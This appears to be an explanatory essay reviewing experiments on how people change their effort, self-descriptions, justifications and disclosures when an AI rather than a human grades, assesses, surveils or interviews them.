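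### Whether to disclose an AI reviewer's criteria

Tax authorities have faced this question for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a secret formula to select tax returns for audit. According to a 1984 court case cited by Murakami and Taguchi, the agency believes that "the uncertainty in the minds of the taxpayers" encourages them to comply. The IRS has since added machine learning to the formula. According to Mondaq, it had 126 AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, with most still in development. Secret rules applied by a machine had the worst results in Paderborn, but human officials still take part in real audits.

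The usual argument for keeping rules secret is that people game published ones. If an employer announces that software checks every expense claim above 200 euros, an employee with receipts for 120 euros can safely claim 199. Companies already adjust the language and structure of their reports to suit machine readers.

The Paderborn students gamed the disclosed rules too, with most of those who lied choosing a moderate exaggeration that carried moderate risk. These lies still did less damage than the bolder ones told under hidden rules. But the disclosed rule was unusually hard to exploit, because any exaggeration could be punished and larger ones were more likely to be. A published threshold lacks this protection, so the result does not support publishing one.

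Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can transparency hurt?*, tested the IRS's worry more directly. They told some participants only the average chance of an audit, and told others how that chance depended on the number of low-income reports in their group of eight. A computer did the auditing. Compliance was 39% among participants told only the average and 43% among those told the details, and the difference was not significant. All participants knew something about their chance of an audit, so the experiment does not test total secrecy. It does show that an authority can explain its rule without making audits predictable, because nobody knew what the other seven would report. Tan and Yim (2014), in *Can strategic uncertainty help deter tax evasion?*, present the rule as a deliberate way to keep taxpayers uncertain.

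The effect of disclosing a reviewer's detection rate also depends on what people believed before. If employees think that software catches half of all false claims and it catches only a tenth, publishing the figure gives them a reason to cheat. Disclosure can deter cheating when the reviewer catches more than people expect. IGC, a research centre, reports that detected tax evasion in Italy rose by 38% when an algorithm chose replacements for the least productive tenth of audits. The Paderborn experiment excludes any such advantage in detection by design, because it gave human and machine the same chance of catching a lie.

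It may also exaggerate the effect of secrecy, because all the participants were students. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) ran a tax experiment with 520 people, including students, employees and self-employed taxpayers. Students complied least and reacted most strongly to an unknown audit probability.

Protte and Mir Djawadi recommend disclosing the rules of automated checks. Where the rules are too complex to explain, they suggest returning the work to humans if the prevented losses cover the cost. The large difference between the two program groups gives reasonable support for disclosure. The evidence for bringing back human auditors is weaker because it depends on the comparison of 81 students under hidden rules.

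A middle course is to announce that larger discrepancies carry a higher risk while keeping the exact triggers secret or random. This may be the only honest form of disclosure for a language model, because its operator often cannot state the odds that it will flag a given claim. Under the Paderborn payoffs, the rising risk makes a moderate lie attractive to a cautious person. If each step of exaggeration added 20 percentage points of risk instead of 10, the best report for a risk-neutral student with a 2 would fall from 6 to 4, and a 6 would pay no more on average than the truth. The increase would have to reach 50 points per step before no lie paid better than the truth. None of the Paderborn groups learned only that bigger lies were riskier, so it is unclear whether people would respond to that warning without seeing the odds.

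## Writing for pay or for charity when an AI does the grading

The auditors in Paderborn could check a card to see whether a student had lied. Most written work can't be checked this way. A grader has to decide whether a paragraph is good, and the writer can only guess what the grader will decide. Two recent replacement comparisons used writing tasks graded by either a language model or humans. In the first, people wrote for money, and in the second, volunteers wrote for a food bank.

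### Twenty captions for a graduate student or for ChatGPT

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In November 2024, each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life, such as children holding skateboards. The instructions said that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. The researchers told 103 people that a graduate student would grade their captions and 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other, and an on-screen reminder named the grader in every round.

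Afterwards, three graduate students and GPT-4o, then the most advanced model in ChatGPT, graded every caption from both groups using the same instructions. Each criterion was worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 9. The students took an average of 54 hours each, and paying them cost $6,480. Using the model cost $11.67, and writing and running the program took a day.

| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
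|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Their captions got lower grades from ChatGPT but slightly higher ones from the students. All five differences are statistically significant in simple tests, but those tests seem to treat the 4,160 captions as independent even though each person wrote 20 of them, which overstates how certain the differences are.

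### Why the bonus depended on rank

Participants received $8 for taking part and another $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the bonus depended on rank, a grader's overall leniency made no difference. Adding a point to every caption's score would leave the same captions in the top 30%. Paying for every caption above a fixed score would have been simpler, but participants' effort could then have depended on how lenient they expected the grader to be. Someone who expected ChatGPT to grade leniently could relax and still expect to pass, while someone who expected it to grade harshly might try harder or give up.

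Even when a bonus depends on rank, writers' beliefs about how well the grader recognises quality can still matter. Suppose the grader's random errors have the same standard deviation as caption quality. A writer who improves an average caption by one standard deviation of quality then raises the chance of a bonus from 23% to 60%. If the errors are twice as large, the same improvement raises it only from 28% to 47%. A person who doubts that ChatGPT can tell good captions from bad ones may therefore have half as much reason to try. Beliefs about what the grader rewards, such as length, can also still matter.

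Sandvik (2024) registered a trial, *Effect of A.I. Evaluators on Creative Output*, that could show how much the form of payment matters. The plan was for 1,000 people to write short promotions for New York City, and for either people or an AI program to score the promotions. Some writers would earn 50 cents for each promotion that scored above 33 out of 100, and others would earn $50 for each one among the ten best. The registry entry gives no results.

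### Whether the captions got worse

Almog and colleagues' main claim about quality is that people wrote worse captions for ChatGPT once length is held constant. Quality was 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower, depending on the grader and, when the grader was a model, on its prompt and settings. These estimates account for each person having written 20 captions, and all are significant at the 5% level.

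An extra 100 characters went with about 1 more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT. The people who expected ChatGPT wrote 22 characters more, so by rough arithmetic, length alone would put them about 0.22 points ahead in the students' grades. They were only 0.10 ahead, so adjusting for length puts them about 0.12 behind. In ChatGPT's grades, they were already 0.27 behind, and the adjustment widens the gap to about 0.38.

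In the students' grades, then, the loss appears only because of the adjustment for length. The choice of grader changed how much people wrote, so comparing captions of equal length may mean comparing different kinds of people. Adjusting for something fixed before the experiment, like age, would not have this problem. Suppose half the participants are diligent and write good captions of 250 characters for any grader. The other half write 200 characters for a person but pad their captions to 250 for ChatGPT. At 250 characters, the captions written for a person all come from diligent writers, while those written for ChatGPT come from both kinds of writer. The ChatGPT group therefore looks worse at that length even if padding made no caption worse.

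The adjusted figure therefore reflects quality per character. An employer who buys whole captions should care more about the unadjusted grades, on which the human and machine graders disagreed.

Pasting explains part of the disagreement. The students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, which were more common in the ChatGPT group. When Almog and colleagues analyzed captions with and without pasted text separately, the students' grades no longer differed significantly between the two groups, but ChatGPT gave the ChatGPT group lower grades for both kinds of caption. Splitting the captions this way has the same weakness as adjusting for length, because the choice of grader also affected how much people pasted.

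The difference in time also largely disappears once pasting is taken into account. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as captions with it. If typing a caption took 101 seconds in both groups and pasting one took a third of that, the groups' different pasting rates alone would produce averages of 94 and 87 seconds, close to the actual 94 and 85. When Almog and colleagues controlled for pasting, they found no remaining effect on time. There is little sign that people who typed their own captions rushed because an AI would do the grading.

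The results still show that people who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions, pasted more and got lower grades from ChatGPT. The lower grades are surprising, since these people could write for the grader that would decide their pay. But the gap is only 0.27 points out of 9 and is based on one model's grades, which the human graders did not agree with. The experiment is good evidence that an AI grader changes how people write, but only weak evidence that their writing gets worse.

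Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept their captions short for a human grader because they expected a person to prefer concise writing. If so, these writers were mistaken, because the student graders rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. People writing for a human and people writing for an AI may both have been adapting to what they thought the grader liked, as people also do when they describe themselves to an AI assessor.

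The researchers also asked how happy people felt, apart from the payment, when their grader gave them a high score. Those graded by a human averaged 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for those graded by ChatGPT. The model in the first section includes only M, the harm of being thought badly of, but people may also enjoy being thought well of by a human reviewer. Nobody has shown that this enjoyment affected the captions.

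### Using ChatGPT to write for ChatGPT

Pasting is an imperfect sign of outside help, since people can paste their own words from another window. Almog and colleagues therefore asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 of the 208 said yes. They then offered a dollar to anyone who could correctly predict whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-written. Twenty-nine predicted that it would, including half of the 26 people who had pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and 13 people who had never pasted. Some of those who never pasted may have retyped what a chatbot wrote, while others may have expected the software to misclassify their own writing.

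Those 26 heavy pasters produced at least 70% of all the captions with pasted text. The groups differ by about 200 such captions, as many as ten people produce if they paste every time. The doubling of the pasting rate may therefore depend on the habits of roughly ten people, and its size could easily be different in another sample.

The researchers' explanation is that people expect a human to think less of someone who relies on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found direct evidence of this fear among 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market. The freelancers categorised images with AI recommendations, and a human resources specialist's assessment influenced who would be invited back at double pay. The freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist saw only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when the specialist could also see how often they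 switched.

Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% as a result. They knew the specialist had instructions to judge them on how accurate they would be in the same AI-assisted task, so hiding their reliance on the AI only hurt their score. However, their fear of being marked down for relying on the AI had some basis. When returning freelancers rated each other, they penalised three extra adopted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

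The evaluator on Upwork was always human, so the experiment does not compare human with AI review. It does show that concern about social image can make work worse. The caption ratings also support this, since the students preferred captions with pasted text. The instructions did not forbid outside tools, and an employer who only wants good captions might be better off if people felt free to use such tools.

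The opposite holds for an exam or a writing test for a job, where the grader wants to know what someone can do alone. A human grader might be a useful deterrent to using AI there. Almog and colleagues cite a study of online workers in which restricting copying and pasting halved the use of language models, and expecting a human grader reduced pasting by about as much.

### Volunteers writing for a food bank

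Employers can pay people to keep trying, but Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied people who had offered to work for nothing in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA. In July and August 2025 they asked 2,280 Americans on Prolific to spend a few minutes on a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages and wrote a message encouraging people to donate to a local food bank.

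The researchers told some volunteers that people would evaluate their message, and others that an AI algorithm, OpenAI's GPT-4, would. They also offered some volunteers in each group a cent for every point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 if it was among the best 20. They secretly timed the writing, and a separate panel of 1,000 people rated the messages.

AI evaluation had a small effect when averaged over everyone. Paid volunteers spent 23 seconds less on their messages when an AI would evaluate them, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Unpaid volunteers spent 7 seconds less, out of almost five minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

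Abel and colleagues then divided the volunteers by commitment to the cause. They had asked them beforehand to rate, from 0 to 100, how much priority the government should give to food shortages over other social problems, and they split the group at the median rating of 80. The table shows how AI evaluation changed the time people spent writing, after adjusting for demographics.

| | Less committed | More committed |
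|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 36 seconds less | 22 seconds more (not significant) |
| Paid | 40 seconds less | 10 seconds less (not significant) |

AI evaluation reduced effort by 11% to 14% among the less committed, while the more committed showed no detectable change. The less committed unpaid volunteers also wrote messages that the panel rated 3.5 points lower out of 100. This fits the model from the first section, in which losing the reviewer's good opinion matters most to people whose own values don't already make them careful.

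Abel and colleagues report that the effect of AI evaluation differs significantly by commitment, both with and without pay. The evidence is good for unpaid volunteers, where the difference is 58 seconds. For paid volunteers, the difference is only about 30 seconds, and the published estimates imply a standard error of roughly 26, so it may well be due to chance. The interaction that Abel and colleagues mark as significant compares paid volunteers under AI evaluation with unpaid volunteers under human evaluation, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the money.

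The researchers' *Pre-analysis Plan* is another reason for caution. They planned in advance to divide the volunteers by commitment to the cause, as one of three main splits, but they listed writing time as an exploratory outcome. The main outcomes were message quality and the amount that volunteers donated from their bonus. Across all volunteers, AI evaluation had no significant effect on either at the 5% level. The finding about effort is therefore promising but needs replication.

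Writing time is as ambiguous here as it was for the captions, because a volunteer who pastes in a message from ChatGPT finishes sooner. It is also only loosely related to quality, since volunteers who spent 162 seconds longer scored only about 2 points higher on average.

That weak link matters for the finding that performance pay did not help, because at a cent per point, those 2 points were worth two cents, plus a slim chance of the $10 prize. The offer still added 42 seconds of writing with human evaluators and 26 with the AI. It didn't close the gap between them among the less committed, though a bonus large enough to live on might do better.

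### Doubts about the grader

Unpaid volunteers rated the AI 0.61 standard deviations worse than people at identifying effective messages, a larger gap than in perceived fairness (0.35) or transparency (0.17). Abel and colleagues think this doubt about the AI's ability is the main reason for the loss of effort. They reason, as in the example of the noisy caption grader, that extra work brings less reward if the grader may not notice it.

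Doubt about the AI's effectiveness explains more of the effect than the other two perceptions do, but it leaves most of it unexplained. Among less committed people, AI evaluation cut writing time by 41 seconds. Adjusting for perceived effectiveness reduces this by about 10 seconds, or a quarter. Even that quarter is uncertain, because the researchers did not assign people their opinions at random. Someone who made little effort may have excused it afterwards by deciding that the AI would not have noticed.

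Two other results are hard to explain if people were weighing effort against reward. The more committed volunteers had similar doubts about the AI but kept writing. Among the less committed, AI evaluation caused nearly the same loss with pay as without it, though the loss should have been larger with pay if the problem were that a poor grader reduces the return on effort. The pay was perhaps too small for a fair test.

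The researchers also tried to make the AI seem more like a human judge by truthfully telling one unpaid group that the AI would assess how "sympathetic, emotionally impactful, and relatable" each message was. These volunteers came to expect emotional language and anecdotes to score well, but they did not rate the AI as more effective or fair, and they did not write for longer. They wrote for about 15 seconds less than unpaid volunteers with human evaluators, while those told only that an AI would evaluate them wrote for about as long as those with human evaluators. Neither difference was significant, but describing a language model as human-like does not seem to be an easy way to restore effort.

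### Criticism from a machine

The caption writers and the volunteers worked undisturbed and were graded afterward. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, studied reviewers who watch people and criticize them while they work. In two of their four studies, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park, first in groups and then alone. After three minutes, a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" told them that they were not coming up with enough ideas. The feed was an account that the researchers had created, so the students it criticized were reacting to the idea of an AI reviewer, not to a working system.

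In the first of these studies, with 157 students, those under AI surveillance later produced an average of 6.07 ideas when working alone, against 8.37 for those under human surveillance. When asked for feedback, 30.9% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of the human group. But the human assistant had visited the call and spoken, while the AI feed was present throughout and sent a text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the next study by having both reviewers stay on the call, without video, and send written messages. The gap in ideas among its 117 students was smaller but remained, at 6.18 against 7.74.

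Schlund and Zitek had expected people to resist because an algorithm made them feel less free. The students did report less autonomy under the AI, and this seemed to explain their complaints. It did not explain why they came up with fewer ideas, since that gap hardly changed when the researchers controlled for autonomy. Students may have found the AI feed distracting or cold. They also had no material reason to please it, because they received their course credit or gift card regardless of how many ideas they had.

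Caption writers produced more text for an AI, whereas these students produced fewer ideas. The caption writers could win a bonus and heard no criticism, and either difference might explain the contrast. Abel and colleagues found weak evidence that criticism matters. A week after the first task, they told their volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median, then asked them for a campaign slogan. Among unpaid volunteers who had scored below the median, those evaluated by the AI spent about 13 seconds less on the slogan than those evaluated by people. This drop of roughly 20% is only borderline significant, and it did not appear among volunteers who had scored above the median.

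If people resent criticism, an employer might reduce that resentment by using AI only to help staff improve. Schlund and Zitek tested this by asking 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the analysis was used to evaluate them, people felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a person and were slightly more inclined to quit. Neither difference was significant when the analysis was used to give them feedback for their development. But this would be little help to an employer who needs the AI to judge people's work.

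Schlund and Zitek ran their studies before the public had access to ChatGPT, and people who now use language models every day might react differently. But familiarity does not seem to help, since frequent AI users among the food bank volunteers responded no better to AI evaluation than the rest. No one seems to have directly replicated the theme park experiments with a working language model. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that whether online workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it depends partly on whether they feel the system judges their behaviour out of context. They surveyed 435 European workers repeatedly, but these surveys cannot show how the same people would have behaved under a human reviewer.

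## How people present and justify themselves to an AI assessor

Job applicants tend to guess that an AI assessor will favor analytical people. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect to be assessed by an AI rather than a person. They tested this "AI assessment effect" in twelve preregistered studies with 13,342 participants.

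Participants usually learned only that "an AI" or "an algorithm" would assess them, so one person may have pictured a language model and another a fixed rule. Without details, they had to rely on their general idea of AI, which the researchers wanted to study.

### How analytical people claimed to be

In some of the studies, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I would figure things out logically". In others, they ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. A pretest had checked that all eight were about equally flattering. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 for someone who puts them all at the top, 26 for someone who puts them all at the bottom, and 18 for an even mix.

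In the rating studies, participants mostly imagined applying to a college or for a job. The ranking determined whether participants could join a research pool, and the pilot study used real Upwork job adverts for an event planner.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | Real job application, rating | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
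| 1 | 513 | Imagined college application, rating | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Imagined job application, rating (lower is more analytical) | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,138 | Imagined application, rating | 5.85 | 5.60 | d = 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,789 | Ranking (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |
| 5a | 2,321 | Ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.10 |
| 5b | 2,370 | Ranking | 19 | 20 | r = 0.06 |
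| 6 | 2,330 | Ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.15 |

The figures are averages for the ratings and medians for the rankings. The difference measured in standard deviations is d, and an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2. In four further studies with a total of 1,424 people, d ranged from 0.22 to 0.72.

The effect is consistent but small, especially when people had something at stake. In Study 4, a randomly chosen person facing the algorithm would have a more analytical ranking than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. De Bellis went further in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), saying that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and lose our humanity in the process. A two-point shift on a scale from 10 to 26 is weak support for that claim.

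The Upwork result is the closest to ordinary hiring but the least certain. The researchers invited 1,861 freelancers in alternating batches, and only a minority applied. Those who dislike AI assessment may have stayed away, in which case the two groups of applicants differed before anyone answered a question. The researchers also asked freelancers to describe themselves "to convince" the AI tool or the recruiter, which encourages them to tailor their answers to the assessor.

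In Study 2, which used a representative American sample, the effect did not depend on how much people knew about AI, how often they used it or whether they liked it. Only age made a significant difference, and the effect was stronger among younger people.

### The 27% who would pass only under AI

In Study 3, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. The first time, the third who were told nothing about assessment averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Replacing the human with an AI therefore added 0.25 points, and introducing AI assessment where there had been none added 0.43. If the unassessed answers are the honest ones, people also exaggerated for the human, but less than half as much as for the AI.

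Participants who met both kinds of assessor averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who hires only people scoring above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. They picked 6 as an example, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

This figure overstates the AI's influence, because people's answers also change from week to week for unrelated reasons. As a rough check, if scores follow a bell curve with the spread that the published results imply, about 31% of people would pass only under the AI, close to the reported 27%, but another 12% would pass only under the human. The net difference would be 19 percentage points, which is still large for an employer with a fixed cut-off.

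An employer who takes the ten best applicants will choose the wrong people when some applicants exaggerate more than others, or when the job needs the intuition that applicants have learned to play down. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the employer would choose the same ten.

### An audience whose tastes people think they know

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a lay belief, which may or may not be true, that AI values analysis above feeling and intuition. In Study 1, participants rated the AI assessor's preference for analysis at 5.79 out of 7 and the human assessor's at 4.19, close to the midpoint. This gap (d = 1.23) is far larger than the gap in how participants described themselves.

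*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, a 2026 paper from University College Dublin, reports a similar belief. On a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason), people rated a typical AI 8.35 and a typical person 4.33. In a bargaining game, 49.2% then accepted ten cents out of a dollar from a supposed AI, compared with 37.5% from a supposed human. Accepting is the "rational" choice, since refusing leaves both sides with nothing. But people may also have accepted because a stingy offer is less insulting from a machine. The AI was also an opponent, not an assessor.

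The self-descriptions resemble the conformity that Tetlock and colleagues found when participants knew they would be talking to a liberal or a conservative. Those participants had learned the listener's views from the experimenter, whereas nobody told Goergen's participants the AI's criteria. The AI was therefore an audience with unknown views, the kind that made Tetlock's participants examine their own views most critically. Tetlock and colleagues allowed that people might both think harder and move toward their best guess of what the audience believes. With an AI, people seem confident enough in their guess to act on it. If so, an employer who uses an AI reviewer without publishing its criteria may still get the conformity that comes with a known audience.

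Goergen and colleagues tested whether the belief causes the effect by trying to change the belief. In Study 5a, some participants wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their median score in the ranking task, where lower scores are more analytical, was 20. This matched the median for people facing a human, compared with 18 for those who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In Study 5b, some participants had to explain in writing how the algorithm could also take feelings and intuition into account. Their median was 21, compared with 20 for the human group.

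These are the best tests of the explanation, but they have two weaknesses. Only the people whose beliefs were altered had to write anything, and in Study 5a more than a fifth of them dropped out, against about 3% of the others. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or obliging. In a separate pretest, the Study 5a exercise closed only a little over half of the gap between beliefs about AI and human assessors, yet in the main study the gap in behaviour disappeared, so the exercise may have worked partly by hinting at what the researchers hoped to see.

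It is also unclear whether applicants are wrong to believe that AI assessors prefer analytical people. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is independent of the candidate's quality. The models penalised an angry tone, and several responded strongly to features of their own prose, though not always favourably. Gemini 3 Flash rewarded its own readable style, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own writing down for being hard to read. The paper does not test whether models prefer applicants who claim to be analytical, but its findings suggest that applicants cannot work out a model's preferences from a general idea of AI.

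Sometimes people know how software will assess them. Investors use software to judge the tone of company filings. In 2011, two researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, and it became a standard for such software. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, firms that expected many machine readers began to avoid those words after 2011. They showed no similar change in their use of words from an older Harvard list that human readers had long known. Machine readers were not assigned to firms at random, but the timing is hard to explain unless managers were writing for the software. The firms seem to have conformed to the software's real criteria much as the job applicants conformed to criteria they assumed.

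Study 6 tested a common compromise: an AI does the early assessment and a human makes the final decision. The median was 19, halfway between the medians for the AI alone (18) and the human alone (20). Having a human make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it, which makes sense if applicants think they must satisfy the AI before any human sees them.

### Justifying a decision to a machine

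Justifying a decision differs from describing oneself. An official who explains why a family lost its benefits is accounting for something that happened, rather than promoting themselves as an applicant does by claiming to be logical. There seems to be no published experiment in which people make a decision and then write their reasons for either an AI or a human who will judge them. We can therefore only infer from related research whether people would give an AI longer or shorter reasons, or admit less doubt to it.

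The closest evidence on reason and feeling comes from *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a small experiment on moral judgements. It suggests that when an AI gives reasons for its moral opinions, people see it as purely cognitive and unbiased, and may bypass their own emotional and cultural sense of right and wrong. However, the AI in that experiment gave its own opinions and did not review anyone else's. Goergen and colleagues found in Study 3 that people facing an AI gave less weight to ethical and social considerations when describing how they would approach a task. That analysis was exploratory, but it raises the possibility that people leave out moral reasons because they think a machine will not value them.

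Firms with many machine readers increasingly avoided negative words in their filings, as well as words of uncertainty and weak modal words such as "might" and "possibly". The published word lists covered all of these, so the firms may simply have been avoiding whatever the software counted. An employee who believes that an AI reviewer rewards confidence might likewise avoid expressing doubt.

People may also put less effort into persuading a machine. *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025) reports three experiments in which consumers who got a bad result from an AI were more likely to turn to a human to get it changed than consumers who got a bad result from a human. They thought a human would be more open to persuasion. This preference weakened when the firm showed them that AI and humans reached similar outcomes. People who think arguing is pointless would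 plausibly write shorter and more formulaic justifications, but the experiments did not measure what people wrote.

The self-presentation studies don't establish whether an AI assessor changes how people think or only how they describe their thinking. Tetlock and colleagues could partly separate the two because they promised participants that their written thoughts would stay confidential, while their attitude ratings would go to the discussion partner. The greater complexity they found with an unknown listener was therefore in notes that the listener would never see. Goergen's participants produced only what the assessor would see, and a person can claim to be systematic without considering more arguments than usual.

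The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could learn that either a language model or a person would judge their reasons, and then decide a realistic case, such as whether to approve a loan. They would write private notes before the official justification. Coders who did not know the intended reader could score both texts for complexity, doubt, and appeals to rules or feeling. Tetlock's scale already captures some of this, since one of its examples of a middling score begins "I'm of two minds on this issue". Comparing the notes with the justification would be most useful, because it would show what people leave out for each kind of reader.

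### What a later investigator needs

What people leave out of a justification matters because the justification often lasts beyond the review it was written for. For example, a loan officer who doubts a small business's sales forecast might refuse it a loan after the owner hesitates over a question about suppliers. An AI reviewer checks that every refusal cites the bank's lending criteria, so the officer writes only that the firm's debts exceed the guideline, which is true, and the refusal passes.

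A year later, the owner complains of discrimination. The investigator wants to know whether the officer had approved other firms with the same debts and, if so, why this one was different. The officer's reaction to the hesitation might have been good judgement or prejudice, but either way the investigator needs to know about it, and it isn't in the file. The file is accurate and complete by the reviewer's criteria, but misleading about why the bank refused the loan.

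Officers write tidy records for human reviewers too. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it whoever is reading, and an officer may be more eager to hide a prejudice from a colleague than from a program. A human reviewer can ask why a particular firm was different, and so could a language model if the bank set it up to do so, but a fixed check for the right criteria could not.

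Evidence from auditing suggests that the form of review people expect affects what they put in the file, and so affects the judgements of later readers. *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, 2009) compared auditors who expected a face-to-face review of their working papers with auditors who expected a remote, electronic one. Remote reviewers generally had more poor documentation to notice and make up for, and their own judgements often suffered. All the reviewers were human, so the experiment shows an effect of distance rather than of machine review. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a competent investigator can simply reconstruct what the writer omitted.

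Telling staff what the AI reviewer checks would correct mistaken beliefs about it, but would also let them tailor their writing to the real criteria. Telling them that a person may read the file later should help somewhat, judging by Study 6. A more direct remedy is to ask staff about what the criteria miss, such as what made the decision difficult and what nearly changed it. The answers would be left out of the AI's score so that staff couldn't raise it by tailoring them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would answer candidly if they knew an investigator might later use the answers against them.

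## What people disclose to machine interviewers

People may find it easier to admit a doubt or a fault to a machine than to a colleague. Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this in an experiment published in 2014 in the journal article *It's only a computer* and a companion conference paper. An animated figure on a screen interviewed people, asking where they came from, how well they slept and what they were most proud of.

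The figure collected answers without judging anyone, so it was not an AI reviewer. But reviewers often have to rely entirely on what people told an interviewer. If people tell a machine more, replacing the human interviewer with one could strengthen oversight, even where replacing the human reviewer would weaken it.

### One virtual interviewer, two descriptions

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had all the participants talk to the same figure with nobody else in the room. They told some participants that artificial intelligence was running the conversation, and others that the figure was like a puppet and that a colleague next door could see and hear them. Separately, they varied who was really in control. The figure was fully automated for some participants, while a hidden operator chose its questions and nods for others.

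Participants who thought the figure was automated reported less fear of being judged badly than those who thought a person controlled it (a questionnaire total of 16.5, against 18.6) and described themselves less flatteringly (56.3 against 59.8). Both differences are a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The conference paper gives 0.75 for the first, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.39. Both measures depended on whether participants believed someone was listening, not on who actually controlled the figure. One participant complained about the people next door, saying "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

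These were all self-reports, but the journal article also has evidence from films of participants' faces, as Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes. People who believed the interviewer was automated displayed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose, according to the abstract quoted in Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. Neither measure counts the facts people revealed.

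The researchers recruited 239 people and kept 154. They dropped 21 because the hidden operator had found out which description the participant had heard. They seem to have dropped the other 64 or so, more than a quarter of the sample, for giving the wrong answer when asked after the interview who controlled the figure. If people who felt at ease were more likely to decide that the figure must be a computer, dropping those who answered wrongly would make the computer look better at putting people at ease. The difference in flattering self-description only just reached significance (p = 0.05), so even a small bias of this kind could have produced it.

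### How much more people admit to a computer, and about what

Researchers compared computers with human interviewers long before anyone could build a talking figure. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 48 samples with about 125,000 people, mostly adolescents and young adults. It compared computer forms only with paper ones, so neither involved a human interviewer.

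| Meta-analysis | Computer compared with | Topic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisband and Kiesler | Face-to-face interview | All | d = 0.62 |
| Weisband and Kiesler | Paper form | All | d = 0.20 |
| Weisband and Kiesler | Either | Sensitive | d = 0.35 |
| Weisband and Kiesler | Either | Not sensitive | d = 0.16 |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper form | Sexual behaviour | Ratio 1.29 |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper form | Drugs, alcohol, tobacco | Ratio 1.17 |
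| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper form | Delinquency | Ratio 1.14 (not significant) |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper form | Having been a victim | Ratio 1.07 (not significant) |

An effect of d = 0.62 means that a randomly chosen person at a computer discloses more than a randomly chosen person in an interview about two times in three. The ratios are more modest: at 1.19, the average across all topics, about 12% of people admit on a computer to something that 10% admit to on paper.

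Most of the increase in disclosure seems to come from removing the interviewer, which a paper questionnaire also does. Using a computer adds a little, and adds more when the subject is more shameful. A later meta-analysis, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, found practically no difference (0.01) between computer and paper in how flatteringly people answered personality and mental health questionnaires. Computers seem to help people admit to particular acts but have little effect on how they describe themselves in general.

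The early effects were also the largest. Weisband and Kiesler found an average effect of 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and a significantly smaller one in studies from 1992 to 1994. They suspected that people had grown used to computers, though students, who presumably knew computers better, showed no smaller effect than other adults. Gnambs and Kaspar found a similar decline through the 1990s, followed by a slight recovery. Figures from the 1970s may therefore not apply to people who talk to chatbots every day.

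### Employees who broke the timekeeping rules

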